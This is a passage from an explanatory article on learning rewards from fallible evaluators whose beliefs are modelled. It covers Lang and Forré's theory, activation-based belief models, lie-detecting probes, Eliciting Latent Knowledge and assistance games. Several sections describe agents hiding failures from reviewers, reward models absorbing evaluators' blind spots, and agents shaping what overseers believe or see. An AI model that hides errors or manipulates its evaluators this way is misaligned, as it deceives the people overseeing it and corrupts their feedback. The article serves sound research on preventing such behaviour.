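The developer's model can produce both the same returns and the same feedback while using quite different features.

Their Theorem 3.2 states that if the developer's model covers the true one and is complete, any values that fit the feedback give the correct return function. Because the model covers the true one, some list of values v̂ reproduces both the feedback and the true returns. Any other list that fits the feedback agrees with v̂ on every observation and, because the model is complete, on every trajectory. It therefore gives the true returns as well.

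If the model covers the true one but is not complete, the true return function is still among the candidates, but the feedback isn't enough to identify it. For example, suppose the developer splits vulnerabilities into injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a program through its inputs, and memory flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. The reviewer doesn't distinguish the two, so the developer can represent the reviewer's values by giving both kinds a −5, and the richer model covers the true one. But if the reviewer only notices injection flaws, the software learns nothing about the value of memory flaws. Under the true model, feedback on any vulnerability the reviewer notices determines the value of all of them.

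Adding features makes a model more likely to cover the true one, but it can also add ambiguity. It can never remove ambiguity, because a covering model can express every change in returns that leaves the evaluator's feedback the same. If reviewers never notice any kind of vulnerability, a model that assigns vulnerabilities a definite value cannot cover the true one, however many features it has.

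A complete model that doesn't cover the true one can be confidently wrong, even if it fits the scores perfectly. Naive learning, for example, amounts to a belief model in which the believed strengths always equal the true ones, so it is complete. It fitted the scores of programs A to D perfectly but valued a vulnerability at 0. Sometimes a poor fit gives the developer a warning. If they merged vulnerabilities and syntax errors into a single feature called "defect", the best fit to the scores of A to E would value a defect at −3.8, and the model's prediction for every program would be off by 0.6.

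### Translating one set of features into another

To check the definition of covering directly, the developer would have to go through every list of values an evaluator might hold. Theorem 3.5 of Lang and Forré connects covering to a simpler condition, that a linear translation Φ turns the developer's features into the evaluator's:

λ(τ) = Φ·λ̂(τ) and ε(o) = Φ·ε̂(o), for every trajectory and every observation

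Φ is a fixed table of weights. In the example with two kinds of flaw, it adds their strengths to get the strength of "vulnerability" and leaves the other three features unchanged. Because returns are weighted sums, the evaluator's values can be translated too, in the opposite direction. If the evaluator gives a vulnerability −5, the developer's model gives −5 to each kind of flaw that counts as a vulnerability. So if a translation exists and the developer's model allows the translated values, the developer's model covers the true model.

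The same table has to work for both what happened and what the evaluator believes. If a security scanner measures vulnerabilities perfectly but the developer has no idea when reviewers notice them, the true strengths are easy to translate but the believed strengths are still unknown. The opposite can happen if the developer predicts reviewers' impressions well from a program's layout and comments but can learn little from these about whether the program is secure.

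A translation can also fail because the evaluator's feature isn't a sum of the developer's. If a program has both an injection flaw and a memory flaw, adding them gives a strength of 2, but the reviewer may only care whether there is at least one vulnerability. In that case the developer can add a feature for having both and use

vulnerability = injection flaw + memory flaw − both

This also holds for probabilities. If the reviewer thinks each flaw is 30% likely and both together 10% likely, they think there is a 50% chance of at least one.

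### A hand, a button and symmetry

The developer can also remove ambiguity by restricting which values are permitted. If the developer knows that some situations must be equally good, feedback on one also determines the value of the others. Lang and Forré use a grid with a hand and a button to show how such symmetries help. The layout and numbers in the following version are invented.

The grid has three rows and three columns. The hand and the button can each be in any of the nine cells, which gives 81 arrangements. The evaluator judges one arrangement at a time. A camera shows only the left two columns. If the hand or the button is out of view, the evaluator thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the three hidden cells.

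Without further assumptions, every arrangement is a feature with its own value. The evaluator sees both objects in 36 arrangements, so the feedback determines those values. The other 45 arrangements produce only 13 different views, and the feedback gives one average value for each view, so 45 − 13 = 32 degrees of freedom remain.

Now suppose the developer knows that only the hand's position relative to the button matters, so moving both together changes nothing. There are then 25 values, one per relative position. The camera shows every relative position in which the hand and the button are at most one column apart, which determines 15 of the values. The other ten are for positions in which the hand and the button are on opposite sides of the grid, where the camera never shows both. The averages give six equations for these ten values.

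If rotating the whole scene by a quarter turn makes no difference either, only seven values are left:

| What the developer assumes about the evaluator's values | Values to learn | Left undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 | 32 |
| Only relative position matters | 25 | 4 |
| Rotating the scene also changes nothing | 7 | 0 |

The camera never shows the hand and the button two columns apart, but it does show them two rows apart, which is the same arrangement after a quarter turn. The clear views therefore determine every value except the seventh, which is for the hand and the button in opposite corners.

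The evaluator never sees the arrangement with the hand and the button in opposite corners. To find its value, the software uses a view with the hand in the top left corner and the button out of sight. The evaluator thinks the button is equally likely to be in any of the three cells on the right. The software already knows the values for the top and middle cells from rotated views. If they are 2 and 1, and the evaluator values the view at 1, then the value for the opposite corner must be 3 · 1 − 2 − 1 = 0.

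The result depends on the symmetries being real. If the button only works when the hand presses it from above, a hand above the button is better than a hand beside it, and the rotation rule is false. The developer would notice this mistake, because the camera shows both arrangements and the evaluator would value them differently. But if the evaluator disliked having the hand in the right column, perhaps because it might hit something there, the developer could not detect this from any clear view. The model would then no longer cover the evaluator's true values.

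Symmetry could likewise supply the missing information about memory flaws in the code review. If the developer permits only values that treat all vulnerabilities alike, feedback from an evaluator who notices an injection flaw is enough to infer how they value memory flaws too.

### When values don't simply add up

The theory requires the return to be a weighted sum of feature strengths, but the features can be complicated. *IR³* (2026) notes that the final layer of its reward model is linear, so any way of splitting the model's internal state into a sum of features also splits its score into a sum. Reward models with such a layer can still learn complex preferences because the earlier layers compute the features. Engineers build reward models this way, but people's judgements may not be weighted sums of features that anyone can name.

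In the code review, a program with a syntax error may not run, so a vulnerability in it does no further harm. The two flaws together are then worth −2, although their separate values add up to −7. The developer can correct this by adding a feature for having both flaws, valued at 5. But to reveal that value, the reviewer must sometimes notice both flaws in one program, and the developer must specify how strongly the reviewer believes that both are present. The reviewer's beliefs about each flaw aren't enough to determine this. If the reviewer thinks each flaw is 50% likely, the probability of both could be anything from 0% to 50%. Ten yes-or-no features have 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so including them all soon becomes impractical as features are added.

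Another problem is that Theorem 3.2 applies only to models that cover the true one exactly, and it does not bound the error in the returns when a model only comes close. Zolnouri and Cayci partly address this for their related method, in which the reward is also a weighted sum of features. If features have a size of at most 1 and the believed probabilities of the states are off by at most one percentage point at each of ten steps, the trajectory's total feature strengths are off by at most 0.2. They add that the analysis could handle a reward that isn't exactly linear by carrying an extra error term.

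However, they assume an evaluator who reasons ideally, not one who misses half the vulnerabilities. That bound also limits only the error in the feature strengths, and when suspicions are weak, a small error there can still cause a large error in the inferred values.

Lang and Forré ran no experiments, so we don't know whether a list of features short enough to write by hand would cover the beliefs of real evaluators. They suggest taking a much longer list from the internal representations of a neural network, but call this proposal "preliminary" in the published abstract.

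## Could a language model stand in for the evaluator's beliefs?

Lang and Forré propose taking the features from inside a language model. As the model reads a text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, one such list has 8,192 numbers. Researchers have found combinations of these numbers that track properties a person could name, such as whether a statement is true. If the activations also track what evaluators care about, the developer doesn't need to list the features or estimate by hand how strongly the evaluator believes in each one.

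### Fitting the reward to what the evaluator saw

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the network the observation that the evaluator judged, and nothing else. Its activations serve as the believed strengths ε̂(o).
2. Find weights v̂, one per activation, so that the weighted sum v̂·ε̂(o) predicts the evaluator's feedback. The network itself stays unchanged.
3. Give the network the full trajectory, including what the evaluator missed. Its activations now serve as the true strengths λ̂(τ).
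4. Score the trajectory with the same weights, v̂·λ̂(τ), and train the agent on these scores.

As a toy example, suppose the network has only two activations, which happen to be the probability that a package installed and the probability that the agent hid an error. The evaluator has scored an open success and a silent log:

| What the network receives | Installed | Hidden error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
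| Log of an open success | 1 | 0 | 10, from the evaluator |
| Silent log | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6, from the evaluator |
| Full record of a run that hid an error | 0 | 1 | −10, from the fitted weights |

The first row gives "installed" a weight of 10. The second row then requires 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · w = 6, so a hidden error has a weight of −10. The software scores the full record at −10, although the evaluator saw only the silent log and gave that run a 6.

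In ordinary reward modelling, the network reads the full response or trajectory and learns to predict the feedback. It would read the error file that the evaluator never opened, but the score would be 6 whether or not the file contained an error, so the network would learn to ignore hidden errors. A more capable network would not necessarily help. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, point out that larger reward models may be better at representing a fallible evaluator's blind spots. Lang and Forré's procedure avoids this problem because, during training, it shows the network only what the evaluator saw.

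The example worked because the network's estimate of trust in the silent log matched the evaluator's. An evaluator who trusted the log 60% and thought a hidden error was no worse than an open failure, worth 0, would also have given the silent log a 6. The software would still have inferred that this evaluator valued a hidden error at −10.

As with any long list of features, using thousands of activations makes covering more likely but completeness harder to reach. Feedback on fewer than 8,192 different observations would leave the value of some combinations of Llama's activations undetermined.

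### The constant that comparisons lose

Comparisons determine the value of each observation only up to an additive constant. This does no harm with a belief matrix, because each row sums to one. Activations need not sum to one, and Lang and Forré note that the unknown constant can then matter.

Suppose an agent claims in every report that it ran the tests, and the evaluator always believes it. To the evaluator, running the tests is worth 4 and a working program is worth 3, so a report of a working program is worth 7 and a report of a broken one is worth 4. Comparing the two reveals the difference of 3, but that difference would be the same whatever value the evaluator placed on running the tests. The software therefore can't calculate how much to deduct when the full record shows that the agent never ran them.

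The developer could recover the missing value from ratings of 7 and 4, provided that a rating of 0 means "worth nothing". If the evaluator added 3 points to every rating out of politeness, the software would estimate the tests' value as 7 instead of 4. With comparisons, the developer could include a report stating that the tests were skipped. The evaluator's belief about the tests would then differ between the two sides of a comparison, so the tests' value would no longer cancel out.

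The previous section fixed the constant with an empty submission, which has none of the features. That is harder here because a network's activations on an empty file are not zero. The developer would have to subtract them from all the other activations, and the feedback would determine only the values of these differences.

### Giving the network the evaluator's blind spots

Lang and Forré offer three ways to make the network's beliefs resemble the evaluator's.

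The simplest method is to withhold from the network whatever the evaluator did not see. If the evaluator saw only the log, the network reads only the log. This assumes that both draw the same conclusions from it, but they may not. The network may infer from a missing line that an installation failed, when most people would not notice. Or evaluators may distrust the agent because they caught it hiding errors last week, which the log does not show. Withholding information also does not help with evaluators who see everything but misunderstand it, like the reader of the proof.

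A developer can instead prompt or fine-tune the network to reason like the evaluator, such as a hurried code reviewer who knows little about memory flaws. This could account for the evaluator's poor understanding as well as missing information. It assumes that the network can predict such a reviewer's conclusions and that imitating the reviewer changes the relevant activations. If the network outputs "secure" while its activations still represent the flaw, the software will fit the reward to the wrong beliefs.

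Fine-tuning also makes it unclear which network should process the full trajectory in step 3. The fine-tuned network may miss the flaws that the evaluator missed. The original network may detect them, but its activations may no longer represent the same things as the fine-tuned network's, so weights fitted to one network may not work for the other.

The third way is to use an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training. The earlier copy receives the observations, and the finished network receives the full trajectories. The developer has to assume that the gaps in the earlier copy's knowledge are roughly the same as the evaluator's. But that copy may give the correct side effects of an obscure drug and still make arithmetic mistakes that no adult would. The activations of the two copies also have to correspond. Where they don't, a developer could try to fit a translation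 between them on easy items, where both copies and the evaluators agree, and hope that it still holds for hard ones.

### Does a direction keep its meaning?

No published experiment appears to have run the whole procedure, but several recent studies test its assumptions. One assumption is that networks represent concepts linearly, so a fixed weighted sum of activations measures how strongly a concept is present. Researchers call the weights a direction and call a program that computes the sum a linear probe.

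Hollinsworth and colleagues used linear probes as lie detectors in preference learning. A trusted evaluator judged the answers that the probe flagged as deceptive, and a cheap, fallible one judged the rest. With the probe set to catch 99% of deceptive answers, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. They say the probes work better on larger models because those models' richer representations separate honest and deceptive answers more cleanly.

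The probes performed much worse on unfamiliar data. When set to catch 90% of deceptive answers, a probe trained on the same kind of data it was tested on wrongly flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest answers. Probes trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For a Qwen model, the rate rose from 1.9% to at least 43%. Step 3 of Lang and Forré's procedure requires a similar transfer, because the software fits the weights on short, partial observations and applies them to full records. A 14% false-alarm rate wastes some of a reviewer's time, but the same kind of error in a reward could be worse, since the agent would learn to seek out the cases that the weights overvalue.

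The meaning of a direction can even change within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction to Google's Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions about basic facts. They then replayed a conversation in which the model, playing a character, described the spiritual power of chakras and called itself a god. Afterwards, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones on that direction, while scores for general science questions changed little. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

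This is a problem for a lie detector but could help a belief model, because the first step calls for a network whose activations represent the evaluator's false beliefs as true. In a scripted argument about whether the model was conscious, the factuality scores switched back and forth as the model played each side, so the change is at least reversible. The 12-billion-parameter version showed a somewhat weaker effect and the 4-billion version almost none.

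A developer could try replaying a conversation in which the model plays a reviewer who overlooks memory flaws. But in these experiments, the model's factuality scores changed much only for questions on the conversation's topic, so the developer would have to know in advance what reviewers overlook. The form of the text also matters. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, its scores for questions on that topic hardly changed.

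### Does playing a person change more than the output?

In a separate study, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that role-play mostly leaves the activations unchanged. They had models play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types from past eras. They used a truth probe to score claims that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

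They also tested the model's commitment by having it assert such a claim and then asking whether it was sure, since many experts disagree. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stands by the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that causes broad misbehaviour | 0.28 | 56% |

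With the first method, the model gave the character's identity in 98% of its answers to questions about who it was, but what the probe measured hardly changed. Prompting alone also had little effect on the activations. The deeper method first trained the model to prefer answers that fit a short description of the character's outlook, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.

The third row is for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in many other areas. The figures in this row are for other false claims, and the shift is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities. Emergent misalignment moved the truth scores most, but it is not useful to a developer who wants to simulate a careless reviewer.

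Deeper training also moved the truth direction. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if unrelated, averaged 0.82 after simple fine-tuning and 0.40 after character training. Fine-tuning that is deep enough to give the network an evaluator's beliefs may therefore make it harder to apply the fitted weights to the original network. Sturgeon and colleagues could still use the original direction to detect the character's false beliefs moving towards "true", but they needed a probe fitted to the retrained model to detect modern truths that the character would have rejected moving towards "false".

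It isn't clear why Lampinen and colleagues found such large changes from a conversation when Sturgeon and colleagues found such small ones from a prompt. The two teams used different models and topics. They also measured activations at different points. Lampinen and colleagues measured them at the model's own answer, after a conversation in which it had apparently made similar claims. Sturgeon and colleagues measured them at the end of a statement from the user, although moving the statement into the model's own turn made little difference to Sturgeon and colleagues' results. A developer would have to check the effect for the particular network, role and kind of blind spot.

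### Do models predict people's mistakes?

A network that plays the evaluator also has to make the evaluator's mistakes. The largest attempt to predict human choices with a language model is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, then tested it on people whose choices it had not seen. On average, Centaur gave a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose. The original Llama gave 56%, and models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments gave 57%. (These are geometric means, calculated from the error scores in the paper.)

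Centaur also did better than Llama on kinds of experiment that were missing from its training data. One of these is especially relevant here because it used logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test, where people make real errors of understanding. Centaur assigned a probability of about 19% to the answers people chose, compared with 15% for Llama. Questions on that test normally have five options, so random guessing would have given 20% if these did too. Fine-tuning on human choices helped, but the result is not evidence that Centaur can tell which mistake a person will make in an argument.

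Training on choices alone also made Centaur's activations better at predicting brain scans of people doing one of the tasks. This suggests that fine-tuning on human behaviour can make a network's internals more human-like, but a match with brain activity doesn't show that the network represents what a person believes about a log.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving like them. In one task, a player chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, these odds swap. A program that repeats the player's last choice will predict the next one correctly most of the time, but if it plays by itself, it will never adapt to the swap. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all.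 In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it made far more mistakes than people do.

The two teams disagree about a third task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left. Pirolli (2025) goes further in *Not Even Wrong*, arguing that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition".

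Some of this criticism matters less for reward learning. Modeling an evaluator who judges separate logs doesn't require a simulator that can play 100 rounds unaided, and the developer has the evaluator's real feedback on each log. But belief-aware learning needs the belief behind the feedback. A network can predict feedback well without representing that belief, because different beliefs can lead to the same score.

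The false-belief task from psychology tests more directly whether someone can track another person's belief. A character leaves the room, someone moves an object while they are away, and the participant predicts where the character will look for it. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested 41 openly available language models on a version of the task. Only 34% were sensitive to what the character could have known, and none fully accounted for the pattern in people's answers. So it seems safer to remove the error file from the network's input than to leave it in with a note that the evaluator did not open it.

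### A failure that becomes an instrument

Another line of research tries to avoid training a network that predicts what a person would conclude. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. People watching the video still see a diamond, but the system's internal model includes the theft. The developers want to train a second program, the reporter, to read that internal model and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

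People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, two different reporters do equally well. One translates what the system represents about the vault. The other, which the report calls a human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would say. After the theft, the first answers no and the second answers yes. People who rely on the second learn nothing they couldn't have learned from the video.

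In belief-aware learning, the second answer is useful in step 1. The evaluators approved of the video because they believed the diamond was there, and the software has to account for that belief to attribute their approval to the diamond's safety instead of to the picture. The human simulator does harm only if the software also uses it in step 3, to determine what actually happened.

But Lang and Forré's procedure could make this mistake without the developer noticing. A network may have one activation for "the package installed" and another for "someone reading this log would think the package installed". When the network is given only what the evaluator saw, the two activations could be equally strong in every example, so the feedback can't show which one the evaluator values. Suppose a success is worth 10, a failure is worth 0, and both activations have a strength of 0.8 for a silent log.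 A fit that penalizes large weights would give each activation a weight of 5. When the network is then given the full record of a hidden failure, the first activation is 0 but the second may still be 0.8, so the run scores 4 instead of 0.

The two representations may well be separate in real networks. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted one direction to whether a historical figure would have endorsed a false claim and another to whether a claim was true. These directions were almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.003.

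Fully inspected runs would help separate them. If an evaluator reads the error file and gives the hidden failure a 0, the software has an example where the package did not install but a reader of the log alone would think it had. The activation for what the reader would think must then have a weight of 0. The developer needs examples like this for each kind of mistake, so someone still has to inspect runs in full, and flaws that nobody can recognise remain a problem.

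A more modest option is to ask the simulated evaluator questions instead of reading its activations. For each log, the software could ask what probability this reviewer would give to the program being secure, and use the answer as the believed strength of that feature. Role-play changes a model's output much more reliably than it changes the activations, and the developer can compare a sample of the answers with those of real reviewers. The developer still needs a written list of features and a separate way to find out which of them each program actually has.

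The questions would have to be directly about the evaluator's beliefs. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked the lightly fine-tuned models questions whose answers depended on the character's false belief, only about a third of the answers were consistent with it. A simulated reviewer might likewise call a program secure but take account of the flaw it was supposed to have missed when asked whether to release the program.

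### Learning from a weaker supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, studies a different way to learn from fallible judgements. They fine-tuned a strong language model on labels from a weaker one and found that the strong model often became more accurate than its supervisor. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The gains were much smaller when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

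This method has no model of the supervisor's beliefs. It relies on the task being easier for the strong model to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. That is plausible if the mistakes look random. But if evaluators approve every silent log, a strong model can easily learn that simple rule. Belief-aware learning can use even a perfectly consistent mistake as evidence of the evaluators' values.

Lang and Forré's procedure still relies on a similar kind of generalisation, because the software fits the weights on observations that the evaluator could judge and applies them to trajectories that the evaluator could not. Since the software can only learn a weighted sum of fixed activations, it cannot build new features to imitate the evaluator's mistakes. But it can still imitate them if the network already represents what people would think, as the example with the two activations showed.

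## What if the belief depends on the agent being trained?

What an evaluator infers from a silent log depends on what they expect of the agent. In the CUDA task, an evaluator who thinks the agent is honest will suppose it stopped after the drivers, while one who has caught it discarding errors will suspect it did so again. When the developer derives the belief matrix from Bayes' rule, this expectation enters as the policy prior, which has so far stayed fixed. But training is meant to change the agent, and evaluators may notice the change.

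### An evaluator who knows the agent exactly

Lang and colleagues consider the extreme case of an evaluator who knows the agent's exact policy, understands the environment and reasons perfectly. They prove that this evaluator's estimates, averaged over the agent's runs, equal the policy's true expected return. This holds even if the evaluator sees nothing, because the evaluator can work out the expected return from the policy and the environment.

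For example, suppose an installation always leaves a silent log, a success is worth 10, a failure is worth 0 and the agent succeeds 60% of the time. The evaluator gives every run a 6, which is 4 too low for the successes and 6 too high for the failures, so the errors average to zero. They would give a 9 to every run of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. They rank the two agents correctly, although they cannot tell which runs succeeded.

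Hiding errors would also stop being rewarded. In the CUDA task with r = 1, an evaluator with 50% suspicion values a silent log at −2 and a logged failure at −4, so naive learning trains the agent to hide its failures. But if an agent always tries CUDA and always hides its failures, every silent log comes from a failure. An evaluator who knew this would value a silent log at −5, lower than a logged failure.

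Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask what a person needs to know for their beliefs to be calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the logs they think are 80% likely to show a success do show one. Knowing the environment and the agent's policy is enough. If the policy keeps changing, knowing the initial policy and its update rule is enough. A calibrated prior over policies is also enough. But when developers train on human feedback, each update depends on all the evaluators' judgements, so an evaluator would also have to know what the others had chosen.

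### How a belief matrix goes out of date

The belief matrix goes out of date when the evaluator's belief changes, which may or may not happen when the agent changes. Suppose a silent log means either a success, worth 10, or a hidden failure, worth −10. The developer knows the value of a success from open examples and infers the value of a hidden failure from the scores:

| What has happened | Evaluator's trust | Trust the developer assumes | Score | Inferred value of a hidden failure |
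|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 80% | 6 | −10 |
| The agent improves and the evaluator notices | 95% | 80% | 9 | 5 |
| The agent gets worse and the evaluator notices | 50% | 80% | 0 | −40 |
| The agent gets worse and only the developer notices | 80% | 50% | 6 | 2 |

In the second row, the evaluator has good reason to trust the agent more, but the software infers from the higher score that hidden failures are good. Training on that reward would encourage the agent to hide failures again. In the last row, the developer has mistakenly updated the matrix to match what the agent really does, but the matrix has to describe what the evaluator believes.

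A developer who tracks how trust changes can learn from the change, just as they can learn from evaluators who hold different beliefs. Only one pair of values, 10 for a success and −10 for a hidden failure, gives a score of 6 at 80% trust and 9 at 95% trust, so the developer could work out both values without the open successes.

The policy prior can also determine whether any ambiguity remains. In an example by Lang and colleagues, an agent starts in state a, b or c. From a it can go to b or straight to c, from b it goes to c, and at c it stays. The evaluator cannot tell a from b. Suppose γ is 0.9 and R(c) is 0. If the evaluator sees two ambiguous views and then c, the agent must have gone from a to b, so the clip reveals R(a) + 0.9 · R(b). If they see one ambiguous view and then c twice, the agent either started in b or went straight from a to c, so the clip reveals a weighted average of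 R(a) and R(b).

Usually the two clips determine both rewards. But if the evaluator thinks b was 0.9 times as likely as a, the two equations carry the same information. When the agent starts in a twice as often as in b, this happens if the evaluator expects it to go straight from a to c 56% of the time. If that expectation drifted from 40% to 70% during training, it would pass through 56%. Near that value, small errors in the assumed belief would cause large errors in the rewards.

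### What evaluators think the agent can do

Expectations about the agent can affect judgements of clips in which the evaluator sees everything. Dandekar and colleagues, whose car on a cliff road appeared earlier, propose that people judge behaviour partly by how well they think the agent will carry it out after training. Their preference model keeps the sigmoid rule but replaces the rewards in each clip with advantages:

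P(evaluator prefers τ to τ′) = σ(β · [Σ γᵗ · A(sₜ, aₜ) along τ − Σ γᵗ · A(sₜ, aₜ) along τ′])

The advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than what the evaluator expects the agent to do in state s, assuming the agent then continues as the evaluator expects. If the evaluator expects perfect behaviour, this becomes the rule based on regret.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent can make a safe move worth 0 or a risky move that leads to a second choice, where it either wins or loses. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the evaluator sees clips that end after the first move. An evaluator who thinks the agent will choose correctly 90% of the time values the risky move at 0.8 and prefers it. If the trained agent chooses correctly only 40% of the time, the risky move is worth −0.2. The evaluator knew what happened in both clips and was wrong only about what the agent would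 do next.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real people's preferences. They recruited 259 people and, after attention checks and balancing, analysed 46 in each of three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched no such video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair showed a faster manoeuvre that was riskier to imitate, such as overtaking a slow car instead of staying behind it.

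People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have answered more cautiously than the other person than to have answered less cautiously. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

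The researchers asked the two video groups which skills the car still needed to learn, to check that the videos had changed beliefs about this particular car and not just made people more cautious about driving in general. GPT-4 rated how safe the answers made the car sound, and the ratings were lower in the group that had seen the crash. The study supports the hypothesis that beliefs about ability affect preferences, but the researchers did not test the formula above against other choice models or train a car on the answers.

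### Which beliefs would be best?

Dandekar and colleagues consider evaluators' beliefs best when the resulting preferences train the best achievable agent. If evaluators give unlimited preferences without error and the agent can learn any policy, they should assume the agent will behave perfectly. A limited agent may do better if evaluators take its limits into account.

The paper bounds the cost of departing from the ideal. If the evaluator misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, then

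loss in expected return ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 lowers the agent's discounted return by at most 10. If there are several errors, δ is the largest one. A tighter bound weights each error by the share of time the agent spends in the state where it occurs (with later steps discounted), so if that share is 5%, the same error lowers the return by at most 0.5. The proof assumes single-step clips, noiseless choices and an agent that learns each state separately. In a neural network, a wrong preference about one state can change behaviour in others.

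The proof also requires the ideal belief to be accurate, but an inaccurate belief can still produce the right preferences. Suppose the trained agent would always lose after the risky move. An evaluator who gives it a 49% chance of winning still prefers the safe move, so this belief leads to the best agent. An evaluator who gives it a 51% chance teaches it to take the risk. The two beliefs hardly differ, but the second lowers the reward by a full unit on every run. The bound holds only for error measured from the agent's true chance of winning, which is zero.

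Accurate beliefs also led to worse agents in some of the paper's simulations. Agents crossed a small grid with cliffs, and a fixed share of their moves was random. When that share was 50%, agents earned −7.4 on average if the evaluator knew the share and −8.5 if the evaluator assumed perfect control. When it was 10%, they earned less if the evaluator knew the share (1.5) than if the evaluator assumed perfect control (3.1).

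Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about the agent's known limits and showing them runs by its latest version between rounds of feedback. They add that these runs should be a representative sample, since a developer could otherwise use the same method to manipulate evaluators. In belief-aware learning, this would also help the developer keep track of the policy prior, because everyone would have seen the same recent evidence. But the evaluators would need full records, because they could learn little about how often the agent hides a failure from even a hundred silent logs.

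### What evaluators think the agent wants

People also form beliefs about an agent's goal. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) studied these beliefs in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, using a cooperative game between a person and an AI agent. Each player could reach one of two targets, and they scored if both reached the same type. They could see each other move but could not communicate. Everyone knew what earned points, so the study was not about reward learning.

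In the researchers' model, the person guesses the AI's target from its moves by Bayes' rule:

belief in target g ∝ prior belief in g × probability of the AI's moves if it were heading for g

The model assumes that people expect the AI to move as a person would, not along the shortest path. To learn how people move, the researchers recorded 190 players and trained a neural network on their games. The network predicted 79% of new players' moves, while assuming that people take the shortest path predicted 45%.

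Another 300 people watched recorded moves and guessed the AI's target. When the moves were not meant to make the target clear, people were right 55–60% of the time, barely better than chance. They guessed much more accurately when the AI had been trained with the belief model to make its target clear.

In the main experiment, 400 people each played with one of five AI designs. The AI that took its partner's beliefs into account scored best, significantly better than one that modelled only how people move (p < 0.0001). In simulations, it scored 0.77 versus 0.66 with a partner who inferred its target, but 0.58 versus 0.63 with a partner who ignored its moves. A belief model can therefore make an AI perform worse when people don't reason as the model assumes. Yu and colleagues also assume that people's ways of reasoning stay stable, but note that long exposure to AI could change them.

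The AI in this study chose its moves partly to influence what its partner believed. This helped the partner because both players had the same goal. An agent that learns to please a mistaken evaluator could use the same skill to maintain the evaluator's false belief.

### Agents that control what the evaluator sees

Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. In the CUDA task, this works because the state records whether the agent discarded the error. They leave out agents that report on their own work, such as one that manages a person's savings and falsely tells them the savings are growing.

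Emmons and colleagues studied in theory whether an agent with the right goal would ever withhold information. They used assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. They define interfering with observations as taking an action that gives the person a less informative signal than another action with the same effects on the world. One signal is less informative than another if someone could produce it by scrambling the other without knowing the true state.

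Some assistants in these games volunteer information. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only after a successful install and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its errors, although naive learning can teach an agent to hide them.

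In other games, the best assistant has to interfere. Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons:

- It knows something the person doesn't. A person asks which versions of CUDA are available, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the other software. If it cannot send a message, it can help by removing the incompatible versions from the list.
- It wants to learn what the person prefers. A person is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look as if it were built around graphics processors, so that the choice reveals which kind the person prefers for later jobs.
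- The person makes mistakes. A short help page says which of two options is better, and a long one also says by how much.

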